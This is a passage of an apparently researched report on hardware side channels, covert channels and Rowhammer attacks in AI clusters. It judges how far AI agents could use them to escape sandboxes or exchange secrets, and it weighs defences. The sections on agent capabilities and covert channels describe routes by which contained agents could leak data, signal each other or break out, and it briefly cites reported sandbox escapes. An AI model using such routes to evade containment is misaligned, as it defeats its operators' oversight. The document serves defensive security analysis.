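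*Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated a cache attack between GPUs on a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight Tesla P100 GPUs. NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, lets a program on one GPU use another's memory and, through it, that GPU's cache. From a neighbouring GPU, the researchers could tell which of six standard programs a victim was running with 99.91% accuracy. A preliminary test also showed differences between four sizes of a small neural network. The researchers did not recover the data these programs were processing, and they ran the tests on a machine with little other activity and few candidates to choose from. They report no reply from NVIDIA.

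The covert channel is more worrying for an operator that wants to keep its own agents apart. Two cooperating programs on different GPUs exchanged 3.95 megabytes a second with a 1.3% error rate. With error correction, they could send a terabyte in a little over three days, while the slow channels described earlier would need years. However, the GPUs were P100s, which date from 2016, and the result may not carry over to current servers.

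GPUs can still compete for shared hardware when the links between them are removed. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested recent RTX 6000 Ada and RTX PRO Blackwell cards without using NVLink. Both GPUs reached the server's main memory through the same controller, so heavy use by one slowed the other.

The attacker used these delays to estimate the length of each answer from a neighbour's language model. The estimates put the answers almost perfectly in order of length, with a rank correlation of 0.99 across five models of up to 14 billion parameters. The attacker could also detect refusals, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on refusals and on other answers) of up to 95.5%, but only in models whose refusals were shorter than their other answers. A refusal suggests that the user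 asked for something the model treats as forbidden, which the user may well want to keep private.

The attack needs a victim program that keeps moving data from its GPU to main memory, as some models do when they don't fit on the card. Even then, it failed on about a third of newly started victim programs. In a test with vLLM and LMCache, software that companies use to run models for customers, the attack produced no usable leak when the data moved in short bursts. Song and colleagues crossed the boundaries between processes, containers and user accounts, but do not claim to have done so between virtual machines.

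Switching off the IOMMU removed the signal in the tests, but doing so would leave most operators worse off, because the IOMMU also blocks several of the Rowhammer attacks that reach the host from a GPU. Placing the two users' GPUs on separate memory controllers nearly eliminated the leak and allows the IOMMU to stay on.

### Leaks between hardware partitions

Tests of hardware partitions are more relevant to large AI clusters, because MIG is a feature of data-centre accelerators. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) found a leak between partitions on NVIDIA's H100 and H200. The partitions had separate sections of the cache, but some activity in one still caused tiny delays in another. An attacker could use these delays to detect, among other things, when a neighbour's program started each of the small jobs that make up its GPU work.

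The timing pattern of these jobs differs between language models. In tests on an H100, the attacker identified which of 20 models a victim was running with about 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. With GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, the attacker also found the exact length of an answer 97.4% of the time. The answers contained 30 to 100 tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces one by one.

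These results assume that the victim handles one request at a time. A busy service usually processes many together, and the attacker could then see a set of answer lengths without knowing which request each belonged to. Gu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that customers who rent only part of a GPU are more likely to handle requests one at a time. On the older A100 and A30 accelerators, cooperating programs could still communicate between partitions, but the attack on language models did not work.

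The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA in June 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report and asked the researchers to keep it secret for three months, but gave no details of any fix for the H100 generation. It said its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate partitions better and so weaken the signal, which the researchers did not measure. They also could not test MIG together with NVIDIA's confidential computing, because the necessary driver did not yet exist. AMD's MI300X has a similar partitioning feature, but the researchers had no access to an MI300X and could not test it. AMD said it would advise customers to follow its existing guidance on side channels.

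*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes another leak, tested on NVIDIA's GH200, a more tightly integrated design that joins an Arm processor and an H100-generation GPU in one module. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses data in main memory and moves frequently used data closer to the GPU. All the partitions share these counters and the driver that responds to them, so activity in one partition can delay or prevent a move in another.

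This attacker could also tell which of 20 language models was running, with up to 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers trained their method on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, which is closer to what a real attacker would face. Their estimates of how many tokens a small model processed were off by 4.6 on average. They also told 25 CPU benchmarks apart with up to 89% accuracy, so a victim may be exposed even without using the GPU.

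NVIDIA acknowledged these findings but does not consider them a security issue. It replied that the leak is coarse and that customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues object that their attack does not need a shared NVLink connection. Neither study of partitions recovered a victim's words or a model's weights, which supports NVIDIA's point about coarseness but is weak evidence about covert channels.

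The table compares the covert channels from these four studies, taking error correction into account. The GH200 figure is approximate for the same reason as the *NVBleed* figure.

| Position of the two programs | Useful bits a second | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs joined by NVLink, DGX-1 (Dutta and colleagues) | about 28 million | 9 microseconds | 3 days |
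| Partitions of one GH200 (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | about 11,000 | 0.02 seconds | 23 years |
| Partitions of one H100 (Gu and colleagues) | 1,570 | 0.2 seconds | 160 years |
| GPUs without a link, RTX cards (Song and colleagues) | 20 | 13 seconds | 12,700 years |

The H100's channel still carried between 770 and 1,300 bits a second when one or two other programs were active. An operator therefore cannot assume that giving two agents separate partitions, or even separate GPUs, will stop them from passing each other a password.

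Virtual machines don't necessarily prevent such leaks either. In a 2026 conference paper, Jin, Guo and Zhang attacked virtual machines that shared a virtualised NVIDIA GPU in a cloud setting. They found the positions of hidden opponents in the video game Counter-Strike 2 and identified web pages another user had opened. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also cite an attack called MIGraine, which leaked information between partitions even when each belonged to a separate virtual GPU.

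All the tests of partitions and virtual GPUs described here used NVIDIA hardware. Their results are weak evidence about AMD's Instinct accelerators, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which have different designs.

### GATEBLEED and power-saving behaviour

Chips save power by slowing down or switching off parts that are not busy, and these changes can reveal earlier activity. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used changes in GPU memory speed as one source of leakage. They report that the kinds of channels they found can work even between MIG partitions.

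The GATEBLEED attack targets Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), an accelerator inside an ordinary processor that speeds up the matrix calculations AI models rely on. AMX first appeared in Intel's fourth-generation Xeon server chips. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, discovered that AMX switches off in stages when idle. An operation takes about 50 processor cycles when AMX is fully on and up to 20,000 when it has to wake from its deepest sleep. A program on the same core can therefore tell how recently another program used AMX.

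This matters for models that do more work on some inputs than on others. The researchers built a transformer, the type of model behind most chatbots, with two sub-networks, or "experts", of different sizes. Texts from its training data tended to go to the smaller expert, which used AMX for less time. The attacker submitted a text, measured the accelerator's state and guessed whether the text had been in the training data, with 81% accuracy.

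The 81% figure refers to membership inference, in which the attacker already had the text and learned only whether the model had probably trained on it. It is not a share of data recovered. The headline of NC State's press release, *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, could easily mislead readers, though Kalyanapu explains in the release that the attack does not steal data stored in the system. Membership can still matter, for example to a patient whose medical scan was used to train a model, or to an author in a copyright dispute.

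The test also favoured the attacker, because the researchers had deliberately made the experts different sizes. In a later article on GATEBLEED, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues call the 81% an upper bound for this set-up. When the sizes differed by at least eight layers, the attacker could always tell which expert had run. With a difference of three layers the accuracy was 69%, and with two it was 46%, no better than guessing.

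The attacker recognised 78% of the training texts but wrongly flagged 16% of the others. Suppose someone tests 10,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data. The attack would flag about 78 of those 100 and 1,584 of the rest, so fewer than 5% of the flagged documents would be training texts. The attack is much more useful for checking a document that someone already has good reason to think was in the training data.

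GATEBLEED can help an attacker obtain stored data, but only in combination with another attack. It used the accelerator's delays to transmit secrets obtained through Spectre at 0.067 bits a second, so a 256-bit key would take about an hour. The combined attack requires a suitable Spectre weakness in the victim's software, whereas the membership test does not.

Intel confirmed the findings, which the researchers reported between May 2023 and May 2024. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the most serious variants. According to Kalyanapu and colleagues, the most practical general remedy is to turn AMX off whenever the processor switches programs, which raises power consumption by 2% to 12%.

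### Timing leaks in inference software

Some leaks between users of an AI service come from its software and would remain even if the hardware isolated every user perfectly. A language model has to process the whole prompt before it answers. Fu, Shao and colleagues explain in *PolicySniff* (2026) that serving software keeps the results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the same opening again in another prompt.

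If the service shares this cache between customers, a faster reply can reveal that someone else recently sent the same opening text. In a hypothetical service that processes 10,000 prompt tokens a second, a 2,000-token opening takes 0.2 seconds to process. A customer whose reply starts 0.2 seconds early can infer that the results for that opening were already in the cache. Fu and colleagues report that attackers have used this kind of timing to infer confidential prompts.

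The attacker has to guess the text first, so the method works best on prompts with few likely versions, such as a standard form with one unknown entry. But the attacker needs only an account with the service and doesn't have to run any code on its machines, so sandboxing agents more strictly would not help.

The operator can fix this without waiting for a chip maker, because sharing the cache was its own design choice. Giving each customer a separate cache removes this signal between customers, but the service must then process the same opening again for each of them, including common instructions that contain nothing private. An operator could reduce this repeated work by sharing only text it has written itself and knows to be public.

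## What AI systems have shown they can do

Human researchers developed nearly all the attacks described so far, and some spent years on the work. An AI agent in a sandbox may have the opportunity to run the same attacks, but it also needs the skill. Reports about that skill are easy to misread because a claim such as "AI can carry out a Spectre attack" could refer to any of four abilities.

The most basic ability is reproducing a published attack, which means writing a working version of one that researchers have already explained, often with example code. The second is adapting an attack to a different chip or different software. The third is finding a leak that nobody has reported. The fourth is using an attack on an unfamiliar production machine, a server in daily use whose hardware, updates and other tenants the agent does not know in advance.

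An agent doesn't have to acquire these abilities in that order. A tool can discover a leak but be unable to steal anything with it. An agent that has never discovered a leak could still do serious harm with an old attack if a server's owner hasn't installed the fix. Only the fourth ability directly threatens containment.

### Reproducing a published attack

The most direct test of the first ability is *uGen* (Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues, May 2026), which had three language models write working programs for two well-known attacks, the original 2018 form of Spectre and a cache-timing attack first demonstrated in 2006. uGen is meant for defenders who want to check whether their own machines and software are vulnerable but lack the expertise to write such programs themselves.

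In one test on an Arm server processor, a single agent failed at the Spectre attack in all ten attempts, while the full uGen system, using the same model, succeeded in seven of ten. The single agent could run its programs and take measurements on the processor, but it had none of the reference material that the full system could consult.

Ten attempts are too few to measure either success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 93% for seven successes and 0% to 31% for none. These ranges don't overlap, so the full system almost certainly has a higher true success rate.

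The single agent also frequently blamed failed attacks on the processor's protections or background noise when the fault was in its own program. A defender who relied on such an agent could wrongly conclude that a vulnerable server was safe, and an attacker's agent might give up on a machine it could have attacked.

The table gives the full system's results on an AMD Ryzen 9 processor.

| Model | Attack | Successes in ten runs | Average cost | Average time |
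|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Spectre | 9 | $3.01 | 5 min 51 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cache timing | 7 | $1.57 | 3 min 43 s |
| GPT-4o | Spectre | 6 | $2.30 | 4 min 41 s |
| GPT-4o | Cache timing | 7 | $1.15 | 4 min 12 s |
| Qwen3-Coder | Spectre | 7 | $1.25 | 5 min 49 s |
| Qwen3-Coder | Cache timing | 8 | $1.22 | 7 min 8 s |

According to the paper's abstract, one working demonstration cost $1.25 and took under four minutes. The detailed results give $1.25 as the average cost of Qwen3-Coder's Spectre runs, but those took almost six minutes on average, so the abstract may refer to a single quick run. Either way, a few dollars and a few minutes replaced work that normally takes an expert much longer. But the price excludes the researchers' preparation, and for two of the three models an expert had corrected some of the Spectre reference material beforehand.

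Attempts are cheap enough that an agent can retry after a failure. GPT-4o had the lowest success rate in the table, 60% on Spectre. If its attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in three tries about 94% of the time, for roughly $7. Real attempts are probably not fully independent, because a model may repeat the same mistake.

The 70% success rate was measured on short test routines, not on attempts to break into computers. A Spectre run counted as a success if the program recovered at least half the bytes of a secret that the researchers had supplied so they could check the answer. Recovering half the bytes of a real 256-bit encryption key would leave 2¹²⁸ possibilities for the rest, far too many to try. The cache test was even easier to pass because it required only a measurable difference in timing and no stolen data.

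The models are also old. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, and Qwen3-Coder followed in July 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, so these models' failures are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

When the researchers withheld the reference material on the AMD processor, GPT-4o produced a working Spectre program in two of ten runs, and the two newer models produced none. With the material, GPT-4o was the weakest of the three at Spectre. Skill at this task evidently did not follow a model's age or general programming ability, so it is hard to guess from these results how a newer model would perform without help.

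### Adapting an attack to another chip

A published attack often fails on a different processor because it depends on details that vary by manufacturer and generation and may be undocumented. According to Dipta and colleagues, an expert normally has to retune and retest an attack by hand for each new chip. So they repeated their tests on an Intel Tiger Lake processor and the Arm processor.

Changing the chip made little difference. With Claude Sonnet 4, the system succeeded at Spectre in all ten runs on the Arm processor, compared with nine on AMD and eight on Intel. Differences that small could easily be chance. GPT-4o succeeded in six runs on each chip and Qwen3-Coder in seven. In the cache-timing attack, every model succeeded in 70% to 80% of runs. Most remaining failures came from faulty reasoning or programming, not missing information about the chip.

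The researchers also tested the models on five variations of the vulnerable routine on the AMD processor. Success rates ranged from 40% to 80% and averaged 67% across the three models, compared with 73% for the standard routine. All five variations came from an earlier publication, so they may have been in the models' training data.

This is good evidence that an AI system can adapt a well-documented attack, at least with the right reference material. But both attacks are among the oldest and best explained in the field, and the original form of Spectre affects so many processors that the weakness was almost certainly there. An agent on an unfamiliar cloud server would not know whether the leak it was trying to exploit still existed.

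Newer attacks would be a harder test than the uGen experiments, which did not include Rowhammer or a leak between virtual machines such as VMScape. A Rowhammer attacker also has to search each memory module or card separately for weak cells. An AI system that could follow a published method, such as the one behind Phoenix, might skip much of the original research but would still have to do this search.

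### Discovering a new leak

Language models have also helped find side channels, though not yet ones that cross a processor's hardware boundaries. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) used AI agents to look for leaks in iOS, the iPhone's operating system. The search found 39 previously unreported measurements, across 24 system interfaces, that an ordinary app could use to infer what the phone's owner was doing in other apps. The app needed no permission from the owner beyond being installed.

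On two older iPhones, the system identified which of 100 apps was open with 98.1% accuracy and which of 100 websites with 96.7%. The best earlier methods scored about 94% on each. When the researchers excluded every channel that earlier iOS studies had reported, accuracy fell only to 95.0% for apps and 90.1% for websites, so Apple could have blocked all of those channels and still left most of the leak open.

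The leak also remained on a recent version of iOS, where the system identified websites with 96.5% accuracy and, in a much smaller test, apps with 82.0% accuracy. Xu and colleagues reported their findings to Apple in January 2026, and Apple was still examining the reports when they wrote the paper.

These discoveries came from software that Apple documents, and the new channels use information that iOS provides to apps on request. The researchers deliberately left out attacks on a processor's internal state. They note that extending their approach to those attacks would require new ways to take measurements, account for noise and check whether a proposed attack is feasible. Even with documented software, they treated the language model's suggestions as needing testing, because models sometimes propose leaks that don't exist.

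Several of the 39 measurements may also respond to the same activity on the phone, in which case they are not independent flaws and a single change to iOS could fix more than one.

Conventional tools have a much better record than language models of finding leaks in processors. Revizor, which Oleksenko and colleagues extended for their tests, and TREVEX, which found the FP-DSS leak, both work without a language model. This kind of search already takes little computing time, since the four leaks that Oleksenko and colleagues found took an average of 22 machine-days each. Most of the effort is the human work of building the tool, deciding which boundaries to test and interpreting strange results. Language models may well help with that work, since much of it is programming and analysis, but neither of the May 2026 studies tested this.

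An agent trying to find a new hardware leak might therefore do better to run an existing tool than to reason about the processor. A sandbox would hinder this, because Oleksenko and colleagues' tool has to run programs on both sides of the boundary it tests, and the agent controls only one side. An agent with a whole server to itself would not have this problem. If that server used the same processor as the machines that run sandboxes, any leak the agent found might also work on those machines.

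### Finding flaws in software and firmware

AI systems have shown far more skill with software flaws than with hardware leaks. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found fewer than 20% of the software vulnerabilities in the academic benchmark CyberGym at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. Over six months, Anthropic's models also found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in important software projects, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000.

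Patching vulnerabilities is slower than finding them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, or about 12%. Some of the reports were probably too recent for a patch, but anyone with a comparable model could look for the same flaws until they are patched.

An attack often has to combine several flaws to get past successive protections. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased research model built in the months before October. Two targeted the Chrome and Safari browsers and needed a single click from the victim. A third took control of Linux machines over a network without any click. Another got past Android's lock screen, and the last remotely stopped Windows machines from working.

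*Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, in controlled tests, Claude's Chrome attack escaped the browser's sandbox and its lock-screen attack extracted files from a locked Pixel 9 phone. The Chrome result is the most relevant to containment because a browser's sandbox, like an agent's, is meant to limit what untrusted code can do. The attack exploited software bugs on hardware that worked as intended.

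A research model found a flaw closer to the hardware, in firmware, the built-in software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. The flaw, made public in October 2026, is in EDK II, the open-source project on which most servers' firmware is based. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), published on 30 November, explains how the model found it. An attacker can use the flaw to run code on a machine that is starting up over a network. That code runs before the hypervisor, so it could undermine any containment the hypervisor later provides.

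The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model found the flaw in early September by reading the source code, without crash reports or testing tools. The model also wrote a fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked before sending it to the project. A system that Google built on its Gemini models had independently found the same flaw in May, after people had overlooked it for 18 years.

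The discovery is less surprising than the flaw's age suggests, because the affected part of EDK II had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023. The attack works only if the attacker can reach the machine over the network during the short time it takes to start. Crashing the machine is then straightforward, but running code on it requires knowing its firmware version.

In a laboratory, Google's researchers used the flaw to make a machine start an unapproved operating system even though Secure Boot, which should prevent this, was switched on. According to The Hacker News, the Google model found the flaw and the research team built the demonstration. A fix exists, but Anthropic warns that it could take months to reach machines in use because each manufacturer has to release its own update.

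### How far this skill carries over to hardware

Much of a hardware attack is arguably a software task. The attacker has to know how the operating system works, recognise which data is valuable, and turn a small advantage into something useful. A model that can combine several flaws to escape Chrome's sandbox would already have much of this skill. Published code for some of the GPU attacks would also help it.

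But the EDK II flaw was in source code that the model could read in full. A processor's design is mostly secret, so an agent has to infer how the processor behaves from measurements that other programs disturb. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows either, but all of its instructions are on the machine that runs it, where a model can inspect them and run them as often as it likes. A model can't inspect a chip's circuits in the same way.

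A failed hardware attack is also harder to interpret than a program crash, which confirms that something is wrong and usually shows where. If the attack produces nothing, the chip may be protected, the machine may be busy or the attack program may contain a mistake. The single agent in the uGen tests often chose the wrong explanation. The full system did much better on the same processor, so good reference material and careful measurement can at least reduce this weakness.

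Waiting is harder to overcome, because faster reasoning does not speed up the hardware. A model that wrote a Rowhammer program in six minutes might still have to wait hours for the memory to fail, as happened in GPUHammer and ECC.fail. Many agents on different servers could reach a first success on one of them sooner, but none could use its results to find the weak cells in another server's memory.

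Spectre-class leaks and cache attacks involve less waiting than Rowhammer. Some produce a first result in seconds or minutes, so an agent could test and correct its program many times in an hour. AI skill will therefore probably carry over to these attacks sooner.

The software results are also a reason not to rely on the agent's ten failures in ten attempts. In less than two years, models went from finding under a fifth of the CyberGym vulnerabilities to finding most of them, and all three models in the uGen tests date from the first part of that period or earlier. How much of this improvement applies to hardware is unknown, because a single set of tests on old models cannot show a trend. Ten Spectre runs with the most expensive model in the uGen tests cost about $30. Even at ten times that price, testing a current model would cost little for a company that relies on sandboxes to contain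 it.

### Attacking an unfamiliar production machine

On a production server, an agent lacks most of the help that the uGen system had. Nobody tells it which processor flaws the owner has patched, and it has no known secret to check its answer against. Other customers' programs add noise. The agent may also have to find its target, and it has to finish before its session ends or someone notices.

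People have overcome many of these obstacles, as L1TF Reloaded and the attacks on Google Cloud Run showed. But in both cases, specialists first spent a long time developing a method for that kind of machine. The uGen tests measured how well an AI system can write a demonstration once the method is known, which is a much smaller part of the job.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October 2026) reports that red-team agents in separate virtual machines exchanged synthetic secrets through a hardware channel. This is the closest published evidence for AI agents, but because the sender was willing, it is weak evidence that an agent could steal a secret from an unwilling victim.

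No agent in the results described here used Rowhammer or a Spectre-class leak to leave its own sandbox. The uGen programs attacked test routines, the iOS study concerned what one app can learn about another, and Anthropic's model exploited software flaws. These results don't rule out such a case. It would most likely appear in an incident report or a system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a new model, and the studies above did not survey those. Operators might also miss such a case, particularly if the agent only read a password from memory and then used it to get out.

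The absence of known hardware attacks by agents would not prove that agents can't carry them out. An agent that can escape through an ordinary software flaw, as in the incidents companies have reported, has little reason to spend hours or days on a hardware attack that may crash the machine. Agents will have more reason to try hardware attacks as operators fix these flaws, so the record so far may be a poor guide to what agents do in a sandbox with fewer of them.

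## Defences for AI compute clusters

An operator can defend a cluster by removing the shared hardware that an attack needs, repairing the hardware, limiting the damage or detecting attempts. Few measures help against all three outcomes of an attack. A measure that stops an agent from reading a neighbour's data may not stop it from sending data out or taking control of the host.

### Dedicated hosts

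By default, a customer's cloud virtual machines share servers with other customers' machines. Google Cloud's *About VM tenancy* explains that a customer who wants a dedicated server pays for all of its hardware plus a premium. AWS sells similar arrangements as Dedicated Instances and Dedicated Hosts. Agents on a dedicated server can't read or corrupt another customer's data through the hardware, but they can still attack the host.

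A cloud provider treats an AI company as one customer even if the company runs agents for a thousand clients, so a dedicated server does not separate those clients' agents from each other. Google Cloud's *sole tenant nodes* page describes labels that keep chosen workloads, such as sensitive ones, on separate servers. An AI company could use these labels to keep sandboxes off the servers that hold its model weights or credentials. It could also accidentally undo that separation by sharing a dedicated server among several projects in the same organisation, which Google allows.

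The price per sandbox depends mostly on how full the dedicated server is. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported a 10% premium when Google launched its dedicated servers. At that rate, a sandbox would cost 1.1 times as much on a full dedicated server as on a shared one, and 2.2 times as much if the dedicated server were half full. A company with many agents could easily fill one of Google's standard dedicated servers, which holds up to 40 virtual machines.

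Google bills for every GPU in a dedicated server, whether or not the customer uses it, and does not offer dedicated servers for several newer GPU machine types, including A3 Ultra and A4.

### Keeping tenants off the same core

When customers share a server, the provider can stop them from using the same core at once and clear any leftover state before another customer uses it. Microsoft's Azure cloud does both, according to Microsoft Research's *Preventing side-channels in the cloud* (2024). Microsoft (2018) reported that its system, HyperClear, let it keep simultaneous multithreading on with a negligible slowdown.

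HyperClear also limits the memory the hypervisor can reach while working for a guest. AWS keeps customers' memory out of its hypervisor's address space, and says this made its servers naturally immune to L1TF. Such a design limits what a leak can expose, even if nobody has discovered the leak yet. It may help explain why L1TF Reloaded stole a key on Google Cloud but read only non-sensitive host data on AWS.

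Companies that run their own hosts have to make these arrangements themselves or switch SMT off. The guidance for Flatcar, a version of Linux for running containers, is to switch it off on affected Intel processors if the host runs untrusted code outside a virtual machine. This includes hosts that run agents in containers. Flatcar also has a setting that switches SMT off only when a known flaw requires it, which saves computing power but does not protect against flaws that nobody has reported.

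Separate cores don't prevent leaks through the last-level cache, which the Google Cloud Run attack used, or through the path to main memory. Microsoft Research built a prototype that also divides the cache and memory path between customers, on a server with an AMD EPYC processor. It closed every side channel the researchers had identified. The slowdown was less than 2% when each customer had its own block of cores and its own channel to memory, and up to 4% with a finer division of memory.

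But the researchers had to work out by experiment which parts of the processor its cores share. They acknowledge that this method is incomplete and would not scale to a cloud with many kinds of processor. They are working with processor makers on future chips that provide this information. Until such chips are available, an operator that needs to prevent two agents from signalling each other should put them on different servers.

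### Whole GPUs and hosts with nothing to steal

Giving each user a whole GPU removes the leaks between programs and partitions on one card. It also prevents attacks like GPUHammer, in which one user corrupted another's model. But it wastes hardware, since an agent that needs a seventh of an accelerator leaves the rest unused. Two GPUs can still leak information through the main memory they share, and a GPUBreach attack on the host works just as well from a card with one user.

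An operator can reduce the harm from a host takeover by keeping valuable data off that host. The model can run on one group of servers and send commands over a network to sandboxes on another, so an agent that takes over a sandbox host finds other sandboxes but no model weights. This separation adds some network delay and gives the operator two groups of servers to manage. The connection between them also becomes a target, but it is a software boundary that the operator can inspect and repair.

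AWS Nitro Enclaves offer partial separation where full separation is impractical. A customer can split off part of a virtual machine to handle keys or other sensitive data. This enclave gets at least one core and its own memory pages, which the original virtual machine can no longer use. Both remain on the same physical server, so an enclave protects the keys less than moving them to another server would.

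### Processor updates

Processor updates mainly prevent an attacker from reading data. Many have little effect on performance. The VMScape fix, for example, causes minimal slowdown in common scenarios. Updates cannot repair weak memory cells, and they close only reported leaks.

A known leak may stay open even after a fix that clears the branch predictor. The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* page explains how the MIT attack of August 2026 got past one such fix on an AMD Zen 2 machine. Linux cleared the predictor as intended, but an ordinary program could influence it again before the kernel used it. The researchers read the password file in five of ten attempts with every default Spectre v2 protection switched on. An operator should install updates promptly but still assume that an agent may be able to read some of its host's memory.

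### Counting every row

DDR5 memory can include per-row activation counting (PRAC), which protects against Rowhammer much more thoroughly than today's target row refresh. The chip counts how many times each row opens. When a count passes a set limit, the chip alerts the memory controller, which manages access to memory, and the controller gives the chip time to refresh the rows at risk (*CnC-PRAC*, 2025). According to SecurityWeek, the Phoenix researchers expect counters of this kind to stop Rowhammer completely. That would prevent Rowhammer attacks from corrupting data or taking over the host.

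Updating the counts slows memory down even when nobody is attacking it. Woo and colleagues cite an average slowdown of about 10% and find that it is larger in faster memory, while *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) reports 8.4% in simulations. *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware* (2025) explains that the delay mainly affects programs that keep switching between rows. Storing the counts in a separate part of the chip avoids much of the slowdown, but *CnC-PRAC* cites an increase in energy use of more than 10% for that design.

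Tripling the refresh rate also slowed the Phoenix test systems by 8.4%. Owners of existing DDR5 memory may therefore be able to protect it against Phoenix with about the same loss of speed. PRAC should also stop stronger attacks, which a higher refresh rate might not.

Most operators can't yet rely on PRAC. It is optional in DDR5, and Woo and colleagues expect wider adoption only with DDR6. *From Fleet to Lab* points out that DDR5 modules may stay in use for another decade. It compares three designs that put the protection in the memory controller instead, where it could also cover those modules. In its simulations, these designs did not slow ordinary programs.

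Processor makers and memory makers also share responsibility for the defence. Intel's *Rowhammer* page describes an intermediate scheme in which the memory controller identifies suspicious rows. The DDR5 standard leaves part of the memory chip's response undefined, so the chip may still decide whether to refresh a row. A buyer therefore has to check that the processor and memory work together, as well as what each supports.

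PRAC can also create a side channel. Its extra refreshes depend on how programs use memory, and *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) found that the timing of these refreshes can leak information. The paper's remedy is to refresh on a fixed schedule regardless of memory use, which reduces speed by 3.4%. Lampson proposed much the same principle in 1973.

### Siloz and memory partitioning

Operators could protect guests from each other without new memory chips. Each memory chip consists of many blocks called subarrays, and heavy use of a row can disturb only rows in the same subarray. *Siloz* (Loughlin, Rosenblum and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypervisor that gives every guest, and the host, its own groups of subarrays, so no guest can disturb another's memory this way.

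An older approach leaves unused "guard rows" between tenants. Protecting all of a tenant's data this way takes at least 50% more memory, and more still on newer chips, where weak cells can be disturbed from further away. Siloz needs guard rows only around the tables that record which memory each guest may access, and it leaves at least 98.5% of memory available for normal use. In tests on Intel Skylake servers, its average speed was within 0.5% of an ordinary Linux hypervisor's.

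The hypervisor needs the subarray size, which the DDR4 standard doesn't require memory modules to report. According to Loughlin and colleagues, a major cloud provider confirmed that memory makers can share this information, and a provider can also determine it through tests.

Siloz suits large guests better than small sandboxes. Each group of subarrays holds about 1.5 gigabytes, so a thousand microVMs with separate groups would reserve about 1.5 terabytes even if each needed only a fraction of its group. An operator could put several sandboxes in one group, but those sandboxes could then attack each other.

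The design prevents a guest from using Rowhammer to damage another guest or take over the host through main memory. It doesn't protect programs inside the same guest from each other, so an agent might still gain administrator rights within its own virtual machine. It also doesn't prevent cache leaks.

### The price of ECC on GPUs

ECC is the main defence available to owners of GDDR cards, although GPUThor has defeated it on one card. Lin and colleagues say it reduces these cards' available memory by 6.25% and their speed by up to 10%. According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, this slowdown applies to machine-learning tasks.

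ECC uses 6.25% of an RTX A6000's memory, or 3 of its 48 gigabytes, and can slow work by up to 10%. At a 10% slowdown, a company would need about 1,111 cards to do the work of 1,000. That is expensive for a large cluster, but ECC would have stopped all four GPU attacks that came before GPUThor. A company might reasonably leave ECC off if it runs only its own trusted programs on these cards, but it has a much stronger reason to switch it on if it lets agents write GPU programs.

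Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error-correcting codes, such as those that can repair the failure of an entire memory chip. These would use more memory and reduce speed, and ECC.fail defeated an Intel code with this ability on DDR4 servers. Error correction inside the chip, available in HBM3 and GDDR7, can hide repaired errors that might have warned the operator of an attack.

Lin and colleagues think PRAC and similar protections could also work in GPU memory, though nobody has measured what they would cost there.

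### Limiting the damage

The IOMMU blocks several of the published routes from a GPU to the host, but not GPUBreach or GPUThor's attack with a silent error. It also does not protect other programs on the same card. Lin and colleagues note that Ubuntu systems commonly leave it off by default, so some operators could improve their protection by turning it on.

Short-lived credentials make stolen secrets less useful. A token that lasts an hour would have expired by the time L1TF Reloaded recovered it, since that attack took about 14 hours on average. It would still be valid after the VMScape attack, which took 18 minutes, or the Cloudflare Workers attack, which would take about two. A lifetime of under two minutes would be awkward to manage, and each renewal would put a new token in memory for the attacker to read.

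Keeping the credential off the agent's machine is safer. A separate service can hold it and add it to requests that the operator allows. The agent can still misuse its access during the session, but cannot copy the credential and use it elsewhere. The operator then has to protect the service, which may hold credentials for many agents.

Restricting network access can prevent an agent from sending secrets out, though it doesn't stop the agent from reading them. Coding agents often need to download software, so an operator can allow a short list of destinations, but an agent may be able to hide data in permitted requests. A strict limit on outgoing data would still protect model weights, since sending a terabyte at a gigabyte a day would take almost three years, but a password would fit within the limit.

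Untrusted programs on the same server can pass data to each other through covert channels, so each can send whatever the least restricted one can. The operator should therefore apply the same limits to all of them.

### Watching for memory errors

Rowhammer is easier to detect than a side channel because it usually causes many errors before one that is useful to the attacker. The ECC.fail attack left warnings in the server's logs for hours. Lin and colleagues suggest watching GPUs for a sudden rise in corrected errors, or in the number of damaged memory rows the card has replaced with spares.

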